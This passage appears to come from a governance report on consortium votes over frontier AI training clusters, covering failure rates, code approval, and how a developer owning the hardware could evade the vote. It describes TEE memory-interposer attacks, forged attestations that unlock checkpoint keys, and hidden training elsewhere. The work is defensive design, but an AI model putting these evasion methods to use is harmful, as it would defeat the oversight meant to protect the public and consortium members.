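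Another safeguard is a ratchet, which lets the rules be loosened but never tightened. This might only require making updates optional, since users would then install only the changes that benefited them. A ratchet would protect users from abusive new rules, but it would also prevent the approvers from tightening the rules in response to a newly discovered danger. Aarne and Petrie think it could work if the rules started out very strict, for example after a serious incident, and the approvers then added exceptions. A ratchet suits a training run poorly, because the members may learn halfway through that the model is more dangerous than they expected.

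Security engineers also use ratchets that work in the opposite direction. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a minimum firmware version number that can only rise, so nobody can reinstall an older version with a known flaw.

Aarne and Petrie would ideally ban certain kinds of future rules altogether. But it is hard to write a program that can tell whether a new rule unfairly disadvantages one state, and it would be just as hard to write one that detects unfairness to a developer.

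### A replacement every hour

The thresholds also have to allow decisions fast enough for a training run, in which machines fail often. Meta's training of Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Lablup's own cluster of 504 newer GPUs had 17 failures in 55 days.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from Meta: 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 GPUs, and a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs.

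Some failures can be resolved by restarting on the same hardware, without replacing a machine. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which this resolved 73 percent of failures and another, at ByteDance, in which it resolved only 22.7 percent. Counting replacements directly is therefore better. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two training runs on 9,600 GPUs. The system removed machines and restarted training in 143 incidents over three months in one run and in 80 incidents over one month in the other.

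The table scales these figures in proportion to the number of GPUs, assuming eight per server.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Per day with 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Interruptions | 47 |
| Lablup | Failures | 61 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions | 29 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | Failures | 80 |
| Wan and colleagues, three-month run | Incidents with machines removed | 16 |
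| Wan and colleagues, one-month run | Incidents with machines removed | 28 |

*SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that failures increase in proportion to the number of GPUs. But Salpekar and colleagues' two figures differ by almost a factor of three after adjusting for the number of GPUs, so the largest clusters may fail more often than a proportional estimate suggests. Even very reliable parts fail often when a cluster has so many of them. *MCCL* (2026) notes that if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first link failure within half an hour.

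A reasonable working figure is 25 replacements a day, or about one an hour. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate at IBM of 2 to 5 percent a month. If that rate refers to servers, a cluster of 12,500 would have 8 to 21 failures a day. A new cluster could fail much more often. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes reducing a daily failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent.

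If each replacement needed a four-hour vote and the whole run stopped in the meantime, the cluster would train for just under an hour between stops, or only 19 percent of the time. Salpekar and colleagues considered 44 percent unacceptable in a case where recovery took ten minutes.

They solved their problem by dividing the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs that can each keep running when others stop. This would also help with slow votes. If 25 groups each lost a machine once a day and waited four hours for a replacement, the cluster would keep about 86 percent of its capacity. The lost 14 percent would still cost $1.4 million a day in the example.

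### Pools and standing rules

Approving spare machines in advance would avoid most of this delay. ByteDance keeps enough spares to cover simultaneous failures 99 percent of the time, which takes only four spares for 1,024 machines. But ByteDance can refill its pool at any time. If the consortium approved new spares once a week, the pool would have to cover a full week of replacements, about 175 on average. About 206 spares, or 1.6 percent of the cluster, would be enough in 99 percent of weeks.

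This estimate assumes a steady failure rate. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster in which the rate varied by a factor of seven. At seven times the usual rate, the pool would last little more than a day. Repaired machines can return without another vote only if they have the same chips. A server with a new GPU no longer matches its entry on the allowlist, so the members should approve spare GPUs along with spare servers.

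The members could also adopt a standing rule that admits any machine with approved hardware and software, up to a maximum number. They could automate this rule with CCF's conditional ballots.

| | What the members decide | What the operator can do without them |
|---|---|---|
| A vote on each machine | Every replacement, about 25 times a day | Restart machines already on the allowlist |
| A pool of approved spares | Which spares are available each week | Choose which approved machines run, and when |
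| A standing rule | The type of hardware, the software and the maximum number | Bring in any machine of that type, including one it has physically altered |

The pool gives the operator very little extra power, as long as the voting service never issues keys to more than 12,500 servers at once. Without that limit, the operator could use the spares to enlarge the cluster. The standing rule gives the operator much more power, because a single altered machine might be enough to leak the model.

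Voting on each machine adds little protection if the members see only an attestation, which the voting service can check by itself. A vote is useful when someone has inspected the machine, and inspectors can examine 200 spares in one visit much more easily than they can travel to the data center every hour. For replacements, a pool of inspected spares therefore seems better than voting on each machine or relying on a standing rule. The members could keep a standing rule for emergencies, limited to perhaps 50 machines a week.

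### Code updates and urgent patches

Training code also changes too often for a committee to review comfortably. ByteDance's one-month run had 31 updates to code or data, and engineers withdrew faulty code another 14 times. Wan and colleagues report that the updates eventually made training 1.58 times as efficient as at the start. A cluster required to keep its first version would therefore have ended the month at 63 percent of the speed the updates made possible.

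ByteDance's procedure leaves some time for a vote. It applies urgent fixes immediately, but other updates wait for the next failure or for 24 hours, whichever comes first. The members could vote once a day on all the routine updates, and the developer could install the approved ones at the next interruption. Installation took about a minute on average, so nearly all the extra delay would come from the review. The developer can undo a faulty update without a vote if the previous version is still on the allowlist. But a version with a security flaw must be removed from the list, even though the developer can then no longer revert to it.

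Urgent patches are harder. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that stopped storage drives from saving data. If the members had approved a particular firmware version for the servers, each repaired machine would fail its check until the members approved the new version.

The consortium could let the developer install urgent patches immediately and hold its vote the next day. Like a standing rule for machines, this would be fast, but it would give the developer the same complete control as a CCF operator that approves code by itself. It would be safe only for code in a sandbox that can't reach the keys or the network.

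A case from Arbitrum, a cryptocurrency network, shows how broad emergency powers can be. On April 21, 2026, its security council froze 30,765 units of the cryptocurrency ether in a thief's account. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council temporarily installed code that could impersonate the account's owner, moved the money and then restored the old code. Releasing the money requires a decision by Arbitrum's ordinary governance. Many users welcomed the rescue, but one, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that nothing limited this power to recovering stolen funds. Others asked for published criteria and a mandatory report after each use.

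Arbitrum's council needs nine of twelve signatures even in an emergency. According to Arbitrum DAO, non-emergency actions need the same nine signatures and a waiting period. The training consortium could copy this by skipping the waiting period for urgent patches while keeping the threshold at five votes. Each party would then need someone who could review and sign at any hour.

If the votes don't arrive in time, the safer choice is to halt the run until they do. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) estimates that returning a failed machine to service takes 18 minutes on average, so even a vote that took a few hours would seem slow to the engineers. A six-hour halt would cost $2.5 million in the example. The developer might accept that once or twice, but if halts like this happened every month, the developer would have a strong argument for the right to patch without a vote.

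## What the owner of the hardware can do despite the vote

A developer that loses a vote still has its servers, building and staff. If it owns the cluster, it can tamper with a server to get at the secrets inside the TEE, train on machines that the members have no vote over, or stop running the cluster. The table compares these choices, using the earlier example of a $1 billion run that takes 100 days on 100,000 GPUs.

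| The owner's choice | What the vote still achieves | Would the members notice? | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a TEE | It stops thieves, rogue employees and managers who aren't part of the plan | Probably not | Under $1,000 in equipment, plus the risk of exposure |
| Train elsewhere | It controls the enrolled model but no other | Not from the ledger | Perhaps $20 million to retrain a copied model, or $1 billion for a whole new run |
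| Refuse to run the cluster | It keeps the checkpoint locked | Immediately | $10 million a day in idle machines, and possibly the model |

### Cheap attacks on a server's memory

A processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules, and a TEE encrypts the data before it leaves the processor. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on this encryption. All three need an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module, so the attacker must be able to open the server.

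WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, says its device costs less than 50 euros. TEE.fail, from the team that developed WireTap, extended the attack to DDR5, which newer servers use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *Poster* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand parts. WireTap took less than 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs.

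| Attack | What the researchers broke | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX (Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines), and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors | Under $1,000 |

Neither chip maker accepted that it had anything to fix. Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand WireTap and Battering RAM, and declined to list them in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It recommended a setting on its newer Xeons that gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position but acknowledged that the new attack also affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory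 Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for mitigations, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

The attack that broke Intel's protection also broke NVIDIA's. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the processor's TEE as its anchor of trust. Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel attestation and presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They could then run GPU workloads without TEE protection and still pass NVIDIA's check. A fix would have to tie the GPU's attestation to the processor's. Two NVIDIA engineers still listed this binding problem as unsolved in June 2026.

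### Why one attestation key matters more than one server

An owner who breaks into a single server can read whatever passes through its memory. That includes the checkpoint's key if the server has loaded the checkpoint, and the owner has 12,500 servers to choose from.

The attestation key, which signs a chip's reports, is even more valuable, because anyone who has it can sign a report about any code on any computer. Chuang and colleagues extracted such a key from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level.

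In the consortium's case, the developer would extract the key from one enrolled server and set up an ordinary computer without a TEE. When the voting service sends its random number, the computer returns a report containing that number and an approved measurement, along with a GPU report from a real server. The service finds everything on the allowlist and releases the checkpoint key. The developer now has a readable copy of the model, and the ledger shows a routine key release. Daily keys don't prevent this, because the same computer can request the next day's key.

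The allowlist offers some protection because it names individual chips. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that the chip maker's certificate ties a stolen attestation key to the chip it came from. An outsider who extracted a key from a secondhand processor would fail the members' check. Chuang and colleagues recommend this kind of list, limited to processors in physically secure places. But the list can't stop an owner who extracts the key from a listed chip. The voting service could watch for a chip that requests keys twice, but several dozen interruptions a day are normal in a cluster of this size, so a second request would look like a restart after a crash.

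The members have a better chance of catching altered training than a stolen copy of the model. They could have another party repeat some of the training steps on separate machines. If the calculation is repeatable, a different result would reveal unapproved code. Copying a model doesn't change any results, so this check wouldn't detect it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the same asymmetry in networks with many operators, where one honest operator can expose a wrong answer but one dishonest operator can leak a secret.

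### A software attack and the slow progress of hardware

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), Shen and Qin showed that an attacker can sometimes forge attestations without opening the server. On AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, they extracted the root secret from which each chip derives its signing keys. AMD designed these keys so that someone who breaks old firmware can't sign as if the firmware were new. With the root secret, Shen and Qin could forge reports for any firmware version, including a fully patched one. The attacker needs control of the host software and firmware, which an operator already has.

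AMD answered that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on an earlier one that used a flaw AMD had already disclosed. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors, so the consortium's members can protect themselves by leaving those processors off the allowlist.

They can't deal with interposers in the same way, since TEE.fail worked on current processors from both Intel and AMD. The memory encryption is weak because it produces the same ciphertext whenever the processor writes the same data to the same place, and an observer can learn from the repetitions. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update to existing processors could change this. An older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, compared with a terabyte on servers. Intel has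 since discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

None of these researchers attacked NVIDIA's newer Vera processor, so its resistance to interposers is still unknown. The Trustless TEE Initiative wants chips that derive their keys from tiny physical irregularities in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. Such a chip would suit the consortium very well, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts it years away from production.

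### Protection that assumes a trustworthy building

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks for a coherent reason. They designed server TEEs for cloud customers, who worry about the provider's administrators and other customers' software but expect the provider to guard its building. A bank that rents a server can reasonably assume that nobody at the cloud company will open the machine and fit a device to its memory. Chuang and colleagues sum up the vendors' position as advice that users "must ensure they trust their cloud."

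A TEE's maker guarantees nothing unless someone trustworthy controls access to the machine. When outside members vote over a developer's own cluster, the developer controls that access, and the members use TEEs because they don't trust the developer. CCF has the same gap, since it doesn't require trust in the operator's software but does require trust in the hardware.

Industry papers sometimes go beyond this limit. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that rents GPU servers from anonymous, unverified owners. Two of the paper's contributors work at Intel, and one of its stated goals is to protect model weights from the owner of the hardware. Each server must attest again about every 72 minutes, always from the same internet address. This would make it harder to move a virtual machine elsewhere,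 but an owner with an extracted attestation key could forge each new report and send it from the right address. Intel's 2025 advisories are a more reliable guide to what TDX can do.

### Proof of Cloud

One response to the interposer attacks is to prove where a machine is. An ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the code but not the location. According to the essay on permissionless TEEs, Google Cloud publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone could run it in a basement and obtain an attestation that looks just like one from a Google data center.

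Data Center Execution Assurance, or DCEA, is meant to rule out the basement. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, combine the TEE with a second security component, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This is a chip, or a virtual version of one, that records which software a computer has started. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM, much as Intel does for the processor. The check then works as follows:

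1. The verifier sends a random number, and both the TEE and the TPM sign reports in reply.
2. The verifier checks the TEE's report against Intel's certificate and the TPM's report against the cloud provider's.
3. Both components have measured the start of the same virtual machine, so the verifier compares their measurements.
4. The virtual machine also contains a hash of the TPM's signing key. If an operator substitutes a report from a TPM in another building, the hash does not match.
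5. The verifier limits the time for a reply, which makes it harder to relay the questions to a distant machine.

If everything matches, the confidential virtual machine is running on a computer that the cloud provider has certified as its own. Rezabek and colleagues built this on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. They also proved, within a formal model, that it works even if the host software is malicious.

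The proof depends on the cloud provider, whom Rezabek and colleagues treat as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party." They reason that a provider that tampered with a server would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That is plausible for a company with thousands of customers and no particular interest in any one of them.

When the developer owns the data center, it also certifies the TPMs. A successful check then shows that the model is in the developer's building. The members already knew that, and the building is where they fear the tampering will happen. The mathematics behind the check is still valid, but the members don't trust the developer, which has a stake in the result. The developer could even certify a TPM somewhere else, since nobody checks its inventory.

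Simpler schemes have the same limitation. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a list of the machines it controls, and a verifier checks that a machine's identity is on the list. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest data center operator could take a listed machine out of the building, and it would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or someone updated the list. Sakurai's TEE Anchor works with chips from several makers and adds only about five milliseconds to a check, but its threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines.

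A variant that doesn't rely on the owner's word already exists on a small scale. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. According to Sakurai, its members witness machines in person, among other checks, and add each one by majority vote. This is close to what the training consortium would need. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that, when it was written, the alliance still relied on human witnesses and had not yet deployed its planned continuous monitoring. At ten minutes per server, witnessing 12,500 servers would take one person about a working year, and each visit would show only that nobody had tampered with the machine by that day.

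### A neutral host

Imamura concludes that a party with an incentive to cheat should not have physical access to the machines that build and audit secret code, even though the standard TEE model would nominally allow it. A developer that hosted them could forge certificates, and a hostile outsider could steal the source code. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral third party host the machines, and considers cloud providers natural candidates because they guard their data centers closely and often keep the locations secret.

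The consortium could follow this advice cheaply for its small machines. It could run the builder and the auditor at a cloud provider with no stake in the developer. If the members also hosted the voting service themselves, the developer could no longer use physical access to change the count or forge an audit certificate. The developer could still attack the training servers, which hold the model.

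Neutral hosting of the training cluster would require the developer to rent its machines from someone else. DCEA would then be useful, because it could show that the training was taking place in the host's building and not the developer's. But the host would have to be willing to lose a very large customer by enforcing the members' decisions. Some of the largest hosts are the developers' partners and may gain from the model's success, so they are hardly neutral. A developer that has already built its own data center would have little reason to give it up.

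### Training outside the enrolled cluster

The developer can also leave the enrolled cluster alone and do the forbidden work on other machines, which requires no skill with hardware. The enrolled servers still attest correctly, the members still vote, and every entry in the ledger is true.

The cost depends mainly on whether the developer has a readable copy of the model. Without one, it has to repeat the whole run, which would take 240 million GPU-hours and cost $1 billion, or about $4.17 per GPU-hour. That is too expensive for most purposes and fairly conspicuous. A hidden cluster a tenth the size of the enrolled one would need 1,000 days, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

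A developer that has a copy of the model can get around the vote with far less hardware than it would need to train a new one. It may have made the copy before enrolling, when no vote applied to it, or extracted it from a broken TEE. Suppose the members have insisted on a penalty for tampering with tests, and the developer wants a version of the model trained without it. If the extra training takes 2 percent of the original compute, it costs about $20 million and occupies 250 servers for 100 days. A company with many data centers could find 250 servers without buying any. The members therefore have more reason to worry about old copies than about a second giant cluster.

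Rented servers leave more evidence of how they are used, since the cloud provider has a contract, sends bills and can measure power use and network traffic. But the provider may not know what its customer is doing. Confidential computing, which keeps the provider's staff from accessing a customer's model, would also hide an unapproved training run.

The vote does not cover any of these machines, but it can make the models trained on them harder to use. Only the enrolled model has a complete record of its checkpoints and software. If regulators or large customers accepted only models with such a record, and attested servers proved which model was answering, the developer could not openly sell a secret model. It could still use the secret model inside the company, and could also have it write training data for the enrolled model and submit that data for approval. The members would see the hash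 of a new dataset, and they might find nothing unusual if they sampled it.

The agreement should therefore cover all of the developer's training, not just one named cluster. It could require the developer to enroll any run above a certain number of GPU-hours, and any further training of an enrolled model, however small. The developer could then no longer excuse a hidden run by saying it took place on a cluster outside the agreement, though the clause would not reveal such a run.

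### Switching off and leaving

The owner can also refuse to run the machines. A vote can withhold permission to train, but it cannot restart a server that the owner has unplugged. If the members approve a safety test that the developer dislikes, the developer can decline to run it. The members can then respond only by ceasing to renew the keys, which also stops the training.

Members would notice a shutdown within minutes, but they might not learn the reason. Large clusters often break down, and an owner could pass off a deliberate stoppage as a network fault. The owner could also delay repairs to the servers that run the members' tests while replacing parts in the training servers within the hour. The consortium could guard against this by making key renewal depend on finished tests, so that neglecting the tests would also hold up the training.

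A complete shutdown costs the developer $10 million a day in the example, but it also hurts any member that wants the finished model. If the developer could afford a two-week shutdown, the members might concede first.

If the developer leaves the arrangement, the effect depends on what happens to the keys. If it leaves without them, it loses the sealed checkpoint and with it most of the run. This gives the members strong leverage late in training, but few developers would sign such an agreement. If the developer can leave with the keys after giving notice, much depends on the length of the notice period and whether training continues during it. With 90 days' notice and no interruption of training, the vote would constrain the developer only for as long as it wanted to stay, because it could give notice on the first day of a 100-day run and receive the keys to a model that was 90 percent complete.

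A compromise would be to stop training on the day the developer gives notice and release the keys six months later. The members could not prevent the developer from eventually continuing as it liked, but they would have six months to warn others, negotiate or ask a government to intervene. This is much weaker than a permanent veto, but a developer might accept it, and having a lawful way out would make secret tampering less tempting.

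Under an agreement without such a way out, leaving after 90 percent of the run would cost a developer that owns its cluster about $900 million. One advantage is that if the developer left at that point without much of a struggle, the members would have reason to suspect that it had already extracted a copy.

### What may still deter a large company

Large companies do not carry out every attack that is technically possible and cheap. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls interposer attacks "loud" because somebody has to obtain the device, get it past guards and fingerprint readers, install it in a live system and retrieve the data. Several people would know, and any of them could talk. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that for a cloud company "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar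 business."

The argument is weaker when the attacker owns the hardware. The owner's guards will let its technicians in, and an engineer who installs an odd-looking memory module may think it is for diagnostics. Two or three people might be enough to extract a key. Using the stolen model would take more people, since engineers have to train it, store it and explain to colleagues where the results came from.

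Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others, and that exposure would cost the company $5 billion in lost business, fines and lawsuits. The chance that someone exposes it is about 6 percent with 3 people, just over 18 percent with 10, and 64 percent with 50. A cloud provider that stood to gain $10 million by spying on one customer would expect to lose money if the risk of exposure were above 0.2 percent, and even one accomplice would bring a risk of 2 percent. The developer in the example could save $900 million by breaking the TEEs when the members stop its run at 90 percent. It would expect to gain from the attempt unless the risk were above 18 percent, which would require at least 10 people to know.

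The numbers are invented, and people who keep a secret together are not independent. But the numbers show why an assumption that is safe for cloud providers is unsafe for a frontier developer, which has far more to gain from one particular model. They also show that the members can improve deterrence by raising the number of people needed to cheat.

There is little real-world experience with these attacks so far. When researchers published TEE.fail, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. This is mildly reassuring about criminals but less so about owners, who could attack their own machines in their own buildings without leaving evidence for an outsider to find.

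The vote strengthens deterrence largely independently of the cryptography. Without it, a few executives can decide to remove a monitor from a training run without breaking any rule, and many of the engineers involved may never learn that anyone objected. If the members vote no, the ledger holds a signed and dated refusal. To go ahead anyway, the company has to open a server, extract a key and send the members false reports, and everyone who helps knows that they are deceiving someone. These people are easier to prosecute, and more likely to refuse, than people carrying out an ordinary management decision.

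The owner's legal exposure depends on the agreement, because opening one's own server is probably not an offense in itself. The agreement should therefore name tampering, false attestations and unenrolled training as breaches, set the damages in advance, and protect employees who report breaches. If a government agency is a member, lying to it may also carry criminal penalties.

Deterrence is weakest when a government wants the breach. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* cites national security letters, which are US demands for records that forbid the recipient to reveal them, and reports more than 11,000 in 2023. Such a letter would not require a company to tamper with a server, but a government with broader powers could order the tampering and keep the employees silent. If that government also had a seat in the consortium, the other members might never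 learn that it had obtained what they had voted to refuse.

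## Giving outsiders a physical hold on the cluster

A developer that owns its cluster can open a server, train elsewhere or switch everything off, because nobody else controls any of the hardware. Outsiders could take some of that control by hosting the machines, inspecting them, keeping signing devices on site, requiring chips that enforce the vote, watching the cables, or owning some of the processors. Hosting by another company is already common, but most of the other measures would take years of work.

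### Who owns the clusters of 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies with very large stocks of chips, and SpaceX runs its own data centers and rents out some of their capacity. By Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 48 percent of the computing power that these five developers used. The estimates have wide margins of error and include the chips that serve customers.

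The largest sites that Epoch AI had observed by early June 2026 show the same split. The last column gives computing power in units of one H100.

| Site | Owner | Users | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 760,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 560,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 510,000 |
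| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 450,000 |

By November, New Carlisle was the largest AI data center by power capacity, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

New projects mostly continue the pattern. Oracle owns the chips at a New Mexico site that OpenAI will use, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026). Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that OpenAI has leased a campus with nearly ten times New Carlisle's current capacity. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of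 leases that had not yet started.

Even under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan for its own data centers, partners will secure the land and power and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The hardest case for an outside vote is a developer that owns and operates its whole cluster. That description therefore fits Google, Meta and SpaceXAI much better than OpenAI or Anthropic.

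### The host as a second key holder

A separate host that holds the building could also hold part of the checkpoint key. The key could be the sum of two random numbers, each useless alone. The members' voting service would hold one number and the host the other, and the approved software would add them inside the server's TEE. The host would send its number only through cables that its own technicians have connected to enrolled racks.

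This would stop the easiest version of the attack with a stolen attestation key. A developer could still set up an ordinary computer in another building and deceive the voting service, but the developer would receive only one of the two numbers and would need an accomplice on the host's staff to get the other. The host would also have to keep the developer's employees out of the server halls, since one of them could fit an interposer to a server with the right cable.

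The members would have to trust the host. Data Center Execution Assurance could confirm that a server is in the host's building, but Rezabek and colleagues designed it to rely on two independent parties, the chip maker and the host. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and when those chips run in their designer's own data center, one company vouches for both the chip and the building.

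The largest hosts may compete with a model as well as gain from its success. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, competitors, investors and customers. A competing host might delay releasing a key to slow the model down. Anthropic's prospectus warns that these companies could put their own computing needs first.

A company that only builds and manages data centers would have less reason to interfere, so the partners in Anthropic Direct might be better key holders than Amazon. But they might depend even more on their tenant. Global Data Center Hub notes that the tenant's promise to pay lets such companies finance construction, and a company that has borrowed against a single tenant's rent will hesitate to stop that tenant's work. The contract could ease this conflict by requiring the tenant to keep paying rent during any halt that the members order.

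Some hosts already have a strong hold of their own. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can end SpaceX's computing agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, and that either can give notice on the first agreement from January 2027. The two agreements are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. But SpaceX can use this power as it likes, and the power would serve the members only if a contract or a law tied it to their vote.

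Giving the host a key requires no new hardware, so this is one of the options closest to ready. Its main weakness is that a developer can change hosts. Anthropic, for example, has built software that distributes its work among several cloud providers and types of chip, partly to avoid depending on any one of them. A developer with such software could move training away from a host that enforced the vote, unless every alternative host had the same duty.

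### Inspecting the machines

The members could also inspect the machines on site. The Proof of Cloud Alliance has tried a small version of this for its register of chips. zkVerify (2025), a member that sells a service for checking cryptographic proofs, describes the register as public and append-only. The alliance also publishes the code for its attestation and verification tools.

The alliance held its first ceremony at Devconnect, a conference for cryptocurrency developers. Participants included the founders of Phala and the head of Secret Network, two projects that use TEEs. They checked five machines hosted by OVH and Leaseweb. They ran prepared scripts, sent random challenges, verified the Intel attestations as they arrived, compared hashes of the results, and exchanged files for a later audit. A sixth machine was to follow within weeks.

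These steps would make it hard for one member to register a false machine unnoticed. But zkVerify lists no step that involves opening a server to look for an interposer. The alliance's methods include facility visits, but zkVerify doesn't describe what inspectors examine there. Its account is also promotional, so it is weak evidence of how well the ceremony would work against an owner who wanted to cheat.

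A cluster of 40,000 servers would hold 320,000 GPUs. If three members each spent ten minutes on every server, one round would take 20,000 hours, or ten working years. Repeating it every month would occupy about 120 people, who would cost $24 million a year at $200,000 each. That is affordable next to a $1 billion training run. The more serious problem is that a month between visits leaves ample time for tampering, since the TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes.

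Inspectors could use their time better by sealing the machines. They could open each machine once, check its memory, close the rack with tamper-evident seals and put cameras on it. After that, inspectors would have to attend each repair. At the failure rate used earlier, 40,000 servers would need about 80 replacements a day. If two inspectors spent half an hour on each, the work would require at least 14 people, and more to cover nights properly. They would live near the site and work there permanently, as some nuclear and bank inspectors do.

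Random inspections need even fewer people, but they work only against large-scale tampering. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one in a thousand new chips would have a 63 percent chance of catching a group of 1,000 compromised chips. Similarly, if inspectors open a random 250 servers in a cluster of 12,500, or 2 percent, they have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one of 250 altered servers. If the developer has altered only one server, which may be enough to copy the model, the inspectors have a 2 percent chance of finding it.

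Ansari judges that physical inspection can be used now, but that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Ansari also argues that governance hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than to make it impossible. Detection seems a reasonable standard for altered training, but not for theft of the model, because the members can't get a stolen model back.

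### Outsiders' keys in someone else's safe

A few small devices are much easier to guard than a cluster, and the internet's domain name system has relied on outsiders to help guard such devices since 2010. The system translates names such as example.org into network addresses. DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps that key in tamper-resistant signing devices at one site in Virginia and another in California. About four times a year, a device signs the working keys for a coming quarter.

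ICANN's staff normally do this with representatives of the internet community, seven for each site. The smartcards that activate the signing devices are kept in safe deposit boxes inside ICANN's safe, and each representative holds the metal key to one box. At least three of the seven must take part. They follow a published script, check the seals on the equipment and watch each step, while ICANN streams the ceremony online. Seven other representatives hold shares of a recovery key, and any five of them can restore the root key from a backup.

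ICANN owns the building, the safes and the signing devices, and the consortium would be in a similar position on a developer's premises. Two events in 2020 showed how much the outsiders' hold depends on the owner's cooperation. In February the lock on a safe failed, and ICANN brought in a locksmith to drill it open. In April the pandemic prevented travel, so representatives sent ICANN their keys and followed the ceremony by video. ICANN had good reasons both times and acted openly. But an owner with bad intentions could also have a safe drilled open, so a safe on the owner's premises mainly ensures that somebody will notice a break-in.

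The members could do better than ICANN's representatives by taking their smartcards home. Drilling open the boxes in the building would then gain the developer nothing useful. It would have to attack the signing device itself, which erases its keys when it detects tampering.

Such a device is easier to guard than a training server. It can stay switched off in a safe for months, while a cluster runs day and night and needs a repair about once an hour. It signs a few short messages that everyone present can check against a script. Its secret is small enough to stay inside one protected module, while a server has to move huge amounts of secret data through its memory at full speed.

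Ceremonies suit rare decisions better than daily ones. The members could use them to change the constitution, install new software on the voting service or recover a lost key. But if they also used each ceremony to approve 90 daily checkpoint keys in advance, the developer would have permission for the rest of the quarter even if the members changed their minds the next morning. ICANN accepted a similar loss of control during the pandemic, when it signed nine months of working keys at once so that it wouldn't need to meet again soon. The members would still need the voting service for daily renewals.

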